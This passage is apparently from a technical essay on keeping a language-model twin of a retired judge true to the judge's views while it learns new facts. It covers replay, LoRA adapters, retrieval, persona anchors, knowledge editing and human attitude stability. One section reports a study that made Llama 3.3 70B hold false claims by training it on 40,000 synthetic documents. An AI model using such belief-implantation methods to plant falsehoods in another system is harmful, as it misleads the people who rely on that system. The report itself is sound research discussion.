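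Replaying the finished model's answers would preserve its mistakes about the judge, as does any method that anchors training to that model. Suppose the model outputs "sometimes" 40% of the time when someone asks about secret trials, although the judge opposed them in every case. Training it to match the finished model's probabilities will keep that figure near 40% through the tax lesson.

The judge's real answers could correct such mistakes. In the InstructReplay study, replaying the dataset's answers caused more forgetting than replaying the model's own. The judge's answers are less likely to do this because the model has already learned from them. None of these studies compared a person's real answers with those of the person's model. Until someone does, the school could use the judge's words for the commitments and the model's answers for general abilities such as following instructions.

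Replaying everything would also teach outdated facts again. Suppose the judge called the plant the cheapest option in thirty letters, and the school writes 270 training examples from the new report. If the questions are the same and all the examples count equally, the old claim makes up 10% of the answers, so the model will repeat it about 10% of the time. With a λ of 0.25 and equal amounts of old and new material, as in InstructReplay, it would be 20%.

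### Choosing and dating the passages

The school could leave out the thirty letters, but some of them may also contain the judge's only remarks on what the state owes future generations. Removing only the sentences about cost would be better, though somebody would have to read the letters and decide which claims the report has made outdated.

The school could also avoid the conflict by putting the year before each replayed passage, so that the model learns to call the plant the cheapest option in 2009 and the most expensive in 2026. Each year then has its own answer, and the model no longer has to compromise between the two. The risk is that the model will treat everything dated 2009 as out of date, including the judge's opposition to executions. The school could reduce this risk by replaying the commitments without a date or with several different years, including the current one. This is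 an inference from the mixing arithmetic, as the experiments above didn't test dates.

If there is too much material to replay in full, one option is to replay what is most relevant to the new data. *Memento* (2026) reports that this worked better than replaying random past examples in a system that recommends advertisements at Meta. Wang and colleagues use a similar idea in their method, STOC, which picks the pieces of the new text that receive the most attention and has the old model continue them to bring out related old knowledge.

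STOC was tested on a model with 0.6 billion weights, trained on a billion tokens of mainly legal text. After training without replay, the model scored 22.5% on the non-legal questions in MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. With STOC it scored 40.2%. It also did better on the legal questions, scoring 30.9% with STOC compared with 24.4% without replay.

For the tax rules, choosing passages by relevance would select what the judge wrote about the state's powers, which is probably where the lesson could do the most harm. For the plant report, it would select the thirty outdated letters. Choosing by relevance therefore works well only after someone has removed the passages that the new fact contradicts.

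Replaying a broad range of writings helps protect views that the judge rarely expressed. Random sampling would seldom pick the two passages where the judge writes "never" about executions. *SPRInG* (2026) tested a method that instead favours rare kinds of material from a user's history. The school could also require every lesson to include at least one passage on each known commitment.

### Costs

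Of replay's drawbacks, computing time is the smallest for a model of this size. InstructReplay doubled the number of texts in each training step and replayed about 3 million tokens of answers, roughly ten times as many as in the new facts. Even so, training on the biomedical facts took 1.6 to 2.2 hours on one graphics chip, compared with 4.8 to 7.9 for RAFT. The original model has to write its answers only once, and the school can reuse them for later lessons.

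Privacy is a more serious problem. Unlike EWC, replay requires the school to keep the judge's letters for as long as the model keeps learning, even though the people mentioned in them never agreed to appear in a training set. Storing the model's generated answers instead only partly avoids this problem, because those answers could repeat passages the model has memorized.

That also complicates requests for deletion. If a former litigant asks the school to delete a letter, removing it from the archive won't remove it from the model's weights. The model's earlier answers may still contain details from the letter, and the next round of replay would train the model on them again.

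*Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) reports a related problem in a study of invented users whose past conversations were put in the prompt. A shortened conversation could still contain a preference that the user had asked the system to forget, so the paper advises deleting such preferences from the stored history itself. To make such a deletion, the school would have to search both the letters and the saved answers, and perhaps rebuild the model from an earlier copy.

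Replay can also repeat a small corpus too often. If the judge left 2 million tokens and the school replayed 3 million with each monthly lesson, the model would train on the whole corpus 18 times a year. If the school gave priority to the few passages about commitments, the model would train on those far more often and might learn to recite them without being able to apply them.

This effect was large for the biographies. After training on one biography per person, Pythia-160M got the first token right for 95.8% of the facts in the original wording but only 15.4% in new wording. After training on five differently worded biographies per person, it got 94.7% right in new wording.

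The ordinary loss keeps pushing the model towards certainty about a repeated sentence. Training the model to match the old model's probabilities should reduce this harm, because the push disappears wherever the two still agree. The school could also reword each passage in several ways, but someone who knows the judge's work would have to check the results, because changing "never" to "almost never" would cause the drift that replay is supposed to prevent.

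## If the base model is frozen, what can still drift?

A frozen base model can't drift, but what the system has learned about the person is usually stored elsewhere, often in an adapter. A lesson that retrains the adapter can change the views the system attributes to the person. If the school freezes the adapter too, whatever it adds for the new facts can still change the answers. The experiments below measured accuracy on standard tasks, the wording of abstracts and reviews, and role-play, so any conclusion about the judge's commitments is an inference.

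### How LoRA works

Most adapters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model consists largely of matrices, tables of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million weights. If the rank *r* is 16, *A* is 16 × 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 × 16. The trainer adjusts 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, which is 0.78% of the number in *W*. α is a fixed number that scales the correction. Training normally starts with every entry of *B* at zero, so a new adapter has no effect until training changes *B*.

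Each layer of the model represents a question as a list of numbers, *h*. *A* measures how far *h* points in each of 16 directions, and *B* turns each measurement into a change in the layer's output. The rank therefore limits how many directions the adapter responds to, but not how strongly. A rank-1 adapter could in principle detect questions about the powers of the state and push every answer to them towards "yes".

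Detaching the adapter restores the base model exactly, because training never changed *W*. This no longer works if the school has merged the adapter into *W* and kept no copy of the original. An adapter that covers four such matrices in each of 32 layers takes up about 34 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so the school could save a copy after every lesson. But people question the model with the adapter attached, so its answers can still change.

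### How a tax lesson can reverse a verdict

A toy model with two weights shows how this happens (the numbers are invented). To answer a yes-or-no question, the model multiplies each weight in *w* by the matching entry of *h* and adds the results to get the score *w* · *h*. A positive score means "no" and a negative one means "yes".

The frozen base has weights (1, −1) and the judge's adapter adds (0, 2), so *w* = (1, 1). The question "May the state ever execute anyone?" has representation *h* = (1, 1), so its score is 2 and the model answers "no". "May the state tax gifts between spouses?" has representation (1, 0), so its score is 1 and the model again answers "no", which was correct under the old rules.

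The new rules allow the tax. A gradient step on this question can only move *w* along (1, 0), so the lesson changes the first weight and leaves the second alone. Suppose the total change is (−3, 0):

| Weights in use | *w* | Tax score | Executions score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| With the judge's adapter | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| After the tax lesson | (−2, 1) | −2 | −1 |

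The model now outputs the right answer about the tax, and it also outputs that the state may execute people. The base weights are still (1, −1).

### Where is the person?

The school can divide the general model, the judge and the new facts in three ways:

| Layout | What stays frozen | What a lesson changes | How to get the finished judge back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for the judge, which every lesson rewrites | The general model | The judge's adapter | Load a saved copy of the adapter |
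| A frozen judge with a second adapter for facts | The general model and the judge | The fact adapter | Detach the fact adapter |
| A frozen judge with facts in documents | All the weights | The text that the model reads | Remove the documents |

If every lesson rewrites the judge's adapter, only the general model stays frozen, and it never held the judge's views. In the toy model, the lesson changes the judge's adapter from (0, 2) to (−3, 2).

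With a separate fact adapter, the judge's adapter stays at (0, 2) and the new one holds (−3, 0). The sum is the same in both layouts, so the score on executions is still −1. Merging the judge into the base before adding the facts gives the same result as keeping the judge in a separate adapter. If the judge is frozen, the school can recover the old answers by removing the fact adapter, but it can't keep them while that adapter is attached.

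Saving a copy of the adapter before rewriting it would allow the same recovery, but a separate fact adapter can be detached briefly, so the school can question the judge's original model without loading a second one. The school can use this to get the old probabilities needed for replay. In daily use, the software can also answer each question with and without the fact adapter and alert someone if the verdicts differ on a subject that no lesson covered. This check roughly doubles the computation.

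The school could also reduce the fact adapter's strength. At half strength, the adapter adds (−1.5, 0), so the tax score is −0.5, the executions score is 0.5, and both answers are right. Any strength between one third and two thirds works here. But a real model has to answer thousands of questions correctly at once, and there may be no strength that works for all of them.

### One adapter through several lessons

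*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) states a common view of adapters in its title, but later results are mixed. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA learned less and forgot less in the InstructReplay study, while Marek and colleagues' adapter forgot more.

An unprotected adapter also seems to forget more as the number of tasks it learns grows. *ELLA*, by Das Biswas, Zhang and colleagues, tested this on the language model T5-Large. With an unprotected adapter, average accuracy was 39.3% after a short series of tasks and 4.2% after a longer one. With full fine-tuning, it was 28.5% after the short series and 7.4% after the longer one.

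Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, followed a single adapter from lesson to lesson. They trained adapters for three models on 500 examples each of three tasks: judging whether Federal Reserve statements favour higher interest rates, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. Each model had one rank-8 adapter, which every task rewrote, and the training used no replay. After each task they measured accuracy on all three tasks, as well as the KL divergence from the base model on a fixed reference set:

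| Model | Average accuracy at the start | At the end | KL after Fed statements | KL after science | KL after arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | 3.0 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.3 |

All of the changes in accuracy came from the adapters. After its second task, Gemma had lost 24 of the 33 points it had gained on Federal Reserve statements. Qwen lost no accuracy on earlier tasks on average and ended far above its starting accuracy. The starting averages are calculated from the gains reported for each task.

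Training on arithmetic lowered all three models' arithmetic scores by 11 to 21 points. A likely reason is that the training answers contained only the final number, which may have taught the models to stop working through the steps. Short training answers had a similar effect in the InstructReplay study.

The same habit could explain much of the KL divergence, because Paula and colleagues measured it only on the first token of the reply. At 8 nats, the first tokens that Gemma now favours had a typical probability of less than 1 in 3,000 in the base model. Learning to begin with a digit would produce such a figure even if the substance of the model's answers stayed the same. For the judge's model, the school should compare whole answers and measure the distance from the judge's finished model, since a faithful model of an unusual judge ought to be far from the base.

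Across 18 checkpoints, higher divergence correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68). The correlation was strong when the models learned the tasks in the order above (−0.85) but weak in reverse order (−0.29), where it could easily be due to chance. The checkpoints also come from only three models, so they aren't independent. Paula and colleagues therefore treat the divergence as a warning sign and set no threshold for action. Although the paper's title includes the word "personalization", none of the training data came from a real user.

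### One adapter per person

OPPU (One PEFT Per User) gives each person a separate adapter, trained with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), the family of methods that includes LoRA. A lesson for one judge therefore can't alter another judge's model, but later lessons for the same judge can still make that judge's model drift.

*SPRInG* tested OPPU and several alternatives on the writing of 100 scientists who had published many abstracts and 100 prolific Amazon reviewers. The researchers divided each person's history into five periods, trained an adapter for Gemma 3 4B on the earliest, and updated it with each later period in turn. After each update, the model had to write the abstracts or reviews that the researchers had held back from that period.

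Their own method updates the adapter with only 30% of the new material, which it chooses by a "drift score". In that paper, drift means a real change in the person, which the model should follow. The score for a passage is

$$S = \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{adapted}}} + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}$$

where the two *p*s are the typical probabilities per token that the base model and the adapted model give to the person's words, and α is a balancing weight, set to 1. Suppose the base gives a passage 0.2 per token and the adapted model gives it 0.1. The score is 0.69 − 1.61 = −0.92. If the adapted model had already learned that kind of passage and gave it 0.4, the score would be −2.30. A garbled passage with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.005 would get −3.91. The method trains on the highest scores, so it prefers readable text that the adapter doesn't yet predict well.

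After each update, the software scores the passages again and stores up to 50 of those that the adapter still predicts worst. The paper calls this store a replay buffer, but the model reads from it when answering and never trains on it. For each request, the software looks for up to two relevant passages. If it finds any, it computes the next token's probabilities with and without them and averages the two sets of probabilities.

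The researchers measured success by ROUGE-1, which is based on how many words the model's text shares with what the person really wrote. For abstracts, the results in the first and last update periods were:

| Method | First update | Fourth update |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no personal data | 0.302 | 0.298 |
| OPPU, trained on the whole history so far | 0.319 | 0.282 |
| O-LoRA, which keeps successive updates at right angles | 0.334 | 0.299 |
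| EWC on the adapter | 0.337 | 0.323 |
| SPRInG | 0.346 | 0.351 |

By the fourth update, OPPU's personal adapter was writing abstracts that resembled the person's own less than the base model's did. EWC slowed this decline, and SPRInG showed no decline. The differences were smaller on reviews, where the base model averaged 0.302, OPPU 0.309, EWC 0.312 and SPRInG 0.326.

Much of SPRInG's advantage came from the stored passages. Its adapter alone averaged 0.324 on abstracts, and reading from the store raised this to about 0.350. Choosing training passages by score also helped on abstracts, where an adapter trained on a random 30% averaged 0.312, but it made almost no difference on reviews.

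A school should hesitate to use this score for a judge with unusual convictions. The score is highest where the base model predicts the person's words better than the adapter does, so it tends to select passages in which the judge sounds more ordinary than the adapter predicts. A new statement of a rare view would score low because the base model gives it a low probability. Over months of updates, this could pull the judge's adapter back towards the base model. The *SPRInG* experiments couldn't have detected this, because they measured word overlap. They also tested each update on new texts from the same period, which shows whether a model keeps up with a person but not whether it retains the person's long-held beliefs.

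### Why right angles don't guarantee the same answers

Giving every lesson its own adapter and freezing the earlier ones doesn't stop interference either. Das Biswas and colleagues point out that the adapters' corrections add up to something like an unrestricted change to the model. The sum of 256 corrections of rank 16 can have rank 4,096, the full rank of the matrix in the LoRA example.

Orthogonal adapters try to prevent this by keeping each new correction at right angles to the earlier ones. O-LoRA adds a penalty to the training loss for lesson *t*:

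$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \lVert A_i^{\top} A_t \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of *A*ᵢ are the directions that adapter *i* uses. The penalty is the sum of the squared dot products between each old direction and each new one, so it is zero when every old direction is at right angles to every new one.

ELLA uses a looser penalty. It adds all the earlier corrections together, multiplies the total entry by entry with the new correction, and penalizes the squared result. A new lesson can then reuse weights that earlier lessons barely changed, but the penalty is large for changing those they changed a lot. ELLA needs to store only the running total, which took 4.2 megabytes in the tests, compared with 31.5 for O-LoRA's past adapters. Both methods took about 4.5 minutes per pass over the data, up from 4 for an unprotected adapter.

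| Average accuracy on T5-Large | Short series | Longer series |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected adapter | 39.3% | 4.2% |
| O-LoRA | 71.6% | 65.3% |
| ELLA | 79.9% | 73.6% |

So separating the corrections can prevent a lot of forgetting. But on the scientists' abstracts, O-LoRA fell to the level of the base model after one further update. Das Biswas and colleagues criticize strict orthogonality for stopping the model from reusing what it learned on earlier tasks when it learns a new one. That may be especially harmful with one person's writings, since next year's abstracts require much the same habits as this year's.

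Even perfect orthogonality wouldn't guarantee that the judge's answers stay the same. In the toy model, the judge's adapter is (0, 2) and the tax lesson is (−3, 0). They are at right angles and have no nonzero entries in the same position, so O-LoRA and ELLA would both give the lesson a penalty of zero. The lesson still reverses the answer about executions, because the change in that answer is the lesson multiplied by the question's representation, (−3, 0) · (1, 1) = −3, which doesn't depend on the judge's adapter.

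A lesson of (−3, 3) would have kept both answers right, with scores of −2 on the tax and 2 on executions. But it isn't at right angles to the judge's adapter, so an orthogonality penalty would discourage it. Training on the tax question alone would never produce it, because that question gives no reason to change the second weight. Replaying the question about executions would provide that reason.

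In a real network, the fact adapter usually changes many layers, so changes to the early ones alter the representation *h* that reaches the later ones. A correction that would be harmless for the old *h* may not be for the new one.

In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate the weights themselves. They looked for the weights most sensitive to each of six kinds of thinking, such as remembering and evaluating, and found that any two of these groups overlapped by less than 0.002%. Their method then trains only the group that matches each new example. They caution that this separation doesn't prove the groups work independently. Two groups that share no weights can still affect the same answer, as the two weights in the toy model do.

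### Facts outside the weights

The school can avoid training on new facts by freezing the judge's model and using retrieval for the tax rules. A document can't affect an answer unless the model reads it, so the model would normally answer a question about executions just as it did before. Removing a document also removes its influence, except in conversations where the model has already read it.

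Fetched text can still change a verdict, because it affects how the model represents the question. In the toy model, the weights stay at (1, 1), but a long passage on the powers of the state might change *h* from (1, 1) to (−2, 1). The score would then be −1, the same as after the harmful lesson. Graham and colleagues saw a milder effect of this kind when they put slanted examples in a prompt. VISA's value rewriter could edit such an answer afterwards, but only as far as its broad value profiles allow.

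Last year's tax rules also remain in the weights. If the search misses the right document, the model will confidently give the old rules. Even if the search finds the new rules, the model may still apply the old ones. The school should therefore test new facts as carefully as old commitments, using questions worded differently from the documents.

### A certificate for the record

A digital fingerprint can show that the frozen part has not changed. In *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed a system that uses one for robots that must keep a certified identity while they learn from experience. The standard function SHA-256 turns seven fixed fields describing the robot into a short code, and changing any field would almost certainly change the code.

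The robot keeps a log of events, and a fixed program condenses the log into a separate table of facts. One entry might record that a grip of 25 newtons works for glass cups, with a confidence of 0.83 after 15 attempts. The planner, which decides what the robot does, can read this table. Qin and colleagues prove that updating the table never changes the code. Their proof is that the code depends only on the seven fields, and the program writes only to the table, which isn't one of them.

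The robot's behaviour can still change when the base model is frozen. In a simulation with two kinds of object, one easy to grasp and one hard, a planner that used the table made about 80% fewer failed attempts than one that tried everything. It stopped trying to grasp the hard kind, which cut its attempts from 1,000 to 544. The robot acted very differently while its certificate stayed the same, as the designers intended. They also acknowledge that the planner's behaviour can drift over years as facts accumulate.

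The law school could use the same method to show that the judge's adapter is the file the judge approved. That would expose tampering, but it would not show how the adapter answers when combined with new facts. The design's record-keeping is more useful for that. Every fact can be traced to the events behind it, and Qin and colleagues recommend logging which facts the planner consulted before each action. If the model gave a strange ruling, the school could use the log to find out which document the model had read beforehand.

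### When the description of the person changes

A model can lose its character even if nobody changes its weights or adds facts. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models given a personality in the prompt contradict themselves and slip out of role as a conversation grows longer. Its system, AI YOU, is meant to prevent this with a memory anchor, a short text about the person's identity, way of speaking, values, limits and recent promises. Every ten turns, a language model rewrites the anchor from the old version and the recent conversation. The person-specific model then answers from the anchor and the latest exchanges instead of the full history.

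A language model judged 100-turn conversations with eight fictional characters and rated fidelity at 4.48 out of 5 with the refreshed anchor and 3.61 with a fixed description. In a second test, seven characters played Werewolf, a game in which players accuse and deceive one another. Refreshing the anchor reduced how far the characters' personality scores moved from their targets for three of four models, with the largest drop for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.036 to 0.008. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the movement rose slightly, from 0.013 to 0.015.

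The twins with a fixed description also had to read the whole conversation, so some of the improvement may come from the other twins' shorter text. Lin and colleagues also say that fictional roles can't show that a twin is faithful to a real person.

For a model of a real judge, rewriting the anchor creates a new way to drift. The rewrite takes in beliefs the twin has recently expressed, so a slip can become part of the description. If the twin once says "only in the most extreme cases" under pressure from a student, the next anchor may list that as the judge's position, and later rewrites would preserve it. The school could avoid this by keeping the commitments in a fixed section, in the judge's own words, and letting the software rewrite only the notes about recent conversations.

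## Which of the person's views should change when the facts do?

A view should change if the person would change it on learning the new fact. EWC, replay and frozen weights can't identify such views by themselves, because each keeps the model close to what it was before it was trained on the fact. They would keep the judge's model defending the power plant even if the cost report would have changed the judge's mind.

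### What the judge would conclude

A better target is what the judge would conclude under each set of facts. Let *J*(*q*, *F*) be the judge's answer to question *q* when the judge believes the facts *F*. At best, an anchor keeps the model's answer at *J*(*q*, *F*_old), but once the model has learned new facts, the faithful answer is *J*(*q*, *F*_new). The judge's answer about executions is the same whatever the plant costs, so an anchor protects the right answer. But the cost may change the judge's answer about the plant, and if it does, a stronger anchor makes the model less faithful.

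Wu and colleagues propose a similar division for personal agents. One part of their user model holds stable features such as values and attitude to risk, and the other holds what the user knows and has experienced. In principle, replacing the knowledge and keeping the values would show how the judge would reason about today's plant. But they report no experiments, and an ordinary language model stores values and knowledge in the same weights.

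The judge's answers to hypothetical cases and past changes of mind, especially any the judge explained, are the best evidence in the corpus of how the judge's conclusions depend on facts.

The school could also build the new fact into the anchor. Before the lesson, it would put the plant report in the finished model's prompt and record the probabilities of its answers. It would then train the updated model to give the same answers without the report:

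$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \operatorname{average}_{q}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid F_{\text{new}}, q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

The report should not change the old model's answer about executions, so there the method works like ordinary replay, but the target answer about the plant changes with the fact. This is an inference from the mathematics of replay, and the method works only if the finished model reasons from the report as the judge would.

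### A test with paired questions

To find out, the school can write two versions of a case that differ only in whether a sound audit finds the plant to be the cheapest low-carbon option or the most expensive. The stakes for the town and the climate stay the same. The judge rules on both versions, preferably some weeks apart, and the model then rules on both and gives its reasons.

| If the plant is cheapest | If the plant is dearest | What the pair suggests about the model |
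|---|---|---|
| Keep it open | Close it | Its view depends on cost |
| Keep it open, as the cheapest option | Keep it open, as the cheapest option | It ignores the new fact |
| Keep it open, as the cheapest option | Keep it open, for the jobs | It has a second reason, which may or may not be the judge's |
| Keep it open | Close every nuclear plant | It turns a fact about one plant into a general view |
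| Close it | Close it | It has lost the judge's original view or never had it |

A second pair would vary whether executions deter murder. The model should answer "never" both times, because the judge does. If its answer changed, it would be treating a commitment as a view that depends on the facts. The right pattern of answers depends on the judge, so the school has to compare the model's answers with the judge's.

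The school can measure this by asking each version of the question many times. If the model closes the plant in 45 of 50 runs when the plant is most expensive and in 5 of 50 when it is least expensive, its sensitivity to cost is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. On executions, the sensitivity should be near zero. A model that answered by tossing a coin would also score near zero, so the school should also check that nearly all the answers are "never".

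A third version should change something irrelevant. For example, the audit could find that the cooling towers need paint. If the model's answer is now to close the plant, it is reacting to the mention of an audit rather than to its findings.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) suggests a strict way of scoring, in which another language model checks that the answer follows the fact and doesn't credit it to the prompt. A phrase such as "the provided facts say" counts as a failure, even in the tested model's reasoning, because the model is meant to treat the fact as its own knowledge. A judge may properly cite an audit, so the school can drop the second requirement. It should still count answers that begin "if this audit is right" separately, since they leave the ruling open.

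The school should run the test before the lesson with the fact in the prompt, and again after the lesson without it. If the model closes the plant only in the first run, it can reason from the fact but hasn't learned it from the lesson. If it leaves the plant open both times when the judge would have closed it, the model lacks the judge's disposition, and further training on costs probably won't supply it.

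### Do models carry a new fact through?

Research on knowledge editing gives some reason for doubt. An editing method replaces one fact by changing a few chosen weights, without training on whole texts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested what happens to related facts. If Lionel Messi changes teams, his league and perhaps his country of residence change too, while his mother stays the same. They called the required changes the edit's ripple effect.

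The evaluation counted only edits that had worked and related facts the model already knew. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% on the related questions. Leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did better, by 29 points on the LLaMA model. In samples of 200 failures, the models gave a new wrong answer or declined to answer at least 68% of the time, rather than repeating the old answer.

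Facts about well-known subjects were harder to update in some ways. When one method was used to update facts in the model GPT-J, accuracy on their logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have many more facts attached. Facts about the subjects the judge wrote about most may be similarly hard to update. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that accuracy also falls as the number of reasoning steps grows, and getting from a cost figure to a ruling takes several steps.

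Later work tries to plan an edit's consequences in advance. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit through to related facts. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error across five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, and the edits disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Edits more often disturbed facts whose representations in the network were closer to that of the edited fact. Their method chooses the new answers together, limits changes that would spill over onto the facts to be preserved, and rejects edits that can't reach most of their targets. It improved both measures by at least 7%.

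GPT-J dates from 2021, and current models may do better. But methods of this kind also require knowing what follows from the edit. We can use a general rule to infer that two children of the same mother are siblings, but there is no such rule for inferring from the price of electricity what this judge would decide.

Training on many texts seems to teach a model a fact more deeply than editing its weights directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They asked indirect questions, for example about a bakery's oven maintenance budget. Direct editing mostly failed. A persuasive prompt worked on the indirect questions, but the model often abandoned the claim when a second model argued against it for four turns. A model trained on 40,000 varied documents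 that took the claim for granted, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, usually passed both tests unless the claim contradicted basic science.

That success carries two risks for the school. At 500 tokens per document, the set would contain 20 million tokens, which is 25 times the amount at which Vennemeyer and colleagues found clear shifts in models' values. Teaching the plant report this thoroughly might therefore disturb the commitments. Slocum and colleagues also wrote out the implications of each claim in detail, because a bare claim leaves too much open. If the school's documents went on to say that the plant should close, the school would be writing the judge's opinion itself, so the documents should go no further than the costs.

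All of these experiments tested facts, so any claim about whether a model would revise a person's verdict after learning a new fact is an inference. People don't reliably revise their own verdicts this way either. Political scientists use the term "dynamic constraint" for the idea that someone who changes one belief also changes related ones. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (Keskintürk, 2025) describes this as often hoped for, regularly tested and rarely found. A model that drew every consequence of the plant report might be more consistent than the judge ever was, and therefore less faithful to the judge.

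### How often do people change their minds?

Adults rarely change their opinions for good over a few years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two explanations for why people answer survey questions differently from one year to the next. Under active updating, people revise their views and the revisions last. Under settled dispositions, they wander from a fixed baseline and return to it. The researchers used people's first two answers to predict their third:

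$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\beta\,y_2 + (1-\phi)\beta\,y_1$$

If people return to a baseline, their first two answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. If changes in their answers last, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ approaches 1. β measures how consistent people's answers are overall.

One question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of them gave the new answer again in the third. Random variation alone would have produced about 129. So only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed evidence of lasting change.

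Across 183 questions from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, about 40% showed no sign of active updating, and no question showed evidence of lasting change in more than 5% of people. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied a different statistical method to the same questions, treating each group of respondents separately. Settled dispositions fit the data better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%, with the rest unclear.

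The strongest exception was confidence in the people running the executive branch. φ was 0.95 in the group interviewed while the presidency changed hands, and 0.57 in a later group interviewed entirely under Barack Obama. For the first group, the wording of the question stayed the same but the government it referred to changed, much as "the plant" now refers to a more expensive one. So evidence that people are generally settled doesn't justify freezing a view whose factual basis has changed. Opinions on gay rights also moved, and on several subjects people under about 30 updated more than older people.

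These panels followed each person for only about four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. The General Social Survey questions also mix opinions with habits such as going to bars, and they don't cover the ten Schwartz values, so the percentages don't measure how stable anyone's deepest values are.

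The school also can't guess from the judge's politics how readily the judge would update their views. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) reports two American studies in which a total of 6,181 participants rated a statement before and after seeing evidence about it. Conservatives and people with extreme views changed their ratings slightly less, but PsyPost's *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?* describes the differences as negligible in practice.

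### Where does the core end?

A view can be stable without being deep. Many people who have taken sugar in their tea for forty years would stop if a doctor told them to. *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, offers a way to tell deep views from merely stable ones. Some people care about a thing so much that they can't bring themselves to act against it, and they wouldn't want to be able to. Frankfurt called this volitional necessity, and one of his examples was Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. By this test, the judge's opposition to executions belongs to the core if the judge would find signing a death warrant unthinkable.

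Volitional necessity is hard to infer from a corpus, because it limits what people can bring themselves to do, and the letters record only what the judge wrote. Even the judge may not know those limits. Frankfurt also described a mother who decides, after careful thought, to give up her child for adoption and finds when the moment comes that she can't.

In *Identification and Identity* (2002), David Velleman denied that people have a fixed core of motives that makes them who they are. He suspected that wishful thinking explains some of the idea's appeal. If he is right, a model of a judge with a permanent list of commitments could keep some that the real judge would have outgrown.

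The school can leave that dispute unsettled, but it needs to know how readily each view would change with ordinary factual news. It could vary a dozen facts about executions, including their deterrent effect, their cost and the rate of wrongful convictions, and count how many leave the judge's answer unchanged. If the answer stays the same for all twelve, the view deserves strong protection. If three of them change the answer, the school should record those three, because simply labeling the view "core" would leave them out.

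### Who may authorise a change?

The school could keep the judge's views as they were at the date of the last letter, follow whatever the judge says later, or use the model to predict what the judge would now think. The choice depends on whether the judge can still answer questions.

A living, competent judge should decide which of their own views change. If the judge comes to accept some executions, the model should be updated to match, and that wouldn't count as drift. Wu and colleagues likewise want users to keep the authority to revise their goals and withdraw an agent's powers, however independently it works.

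Updating the model after every new remark would be a mistake, though some personalisation methods, such as SPRInG, update automatically from recent writing. Of the 257 people who changed their answer on abortion, 110 had changed back by the next interview, about two years later. The school should ask the judge again before retraining the model.

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that would suit this. The software records each proposed change to a persona's lasting beliefs, along with the events that support it and where it applies. The change takes effect only after review, and the software keeps the earlier versions. The demonstration used a television character, so it doesn't show that the proposed changes would match a real person's. The judge, not the school, should review changes to the judge's model, because the school might welcome a version that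 offends fewer donors.

The judge may prefer to freeze the model as a record of opinions held at retirement. That is reasonable if users can see the date, but the judge should be free to reverse the decision. Silicon Canals reports a study in which 887 Americans estimated how much personality changes over a lifetime. They underestimated the cumulative change on every comparison with data from about 167,000 people. The study mainly concerned personality traits, so it is only indirect evidence about values.

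For patients who can no longer decide, medicine has a standard called substituted judgment, under which a surrogate, often a relative, tries to choose as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances from the moral claim that the answer should guide treatment. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* ties the factual question to the values the patient held when last autonomous. Answering it therefore means applying those earlier values to the current diagnosis and available treatments.

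Surrogates often guess a patient's wishes wrongly, and they find the task distressing. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would estimate those wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age, religion and education (*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*). Critics objected that treatment should reflect the patient's own values rather than those of a demographic group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with a version built on a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient.

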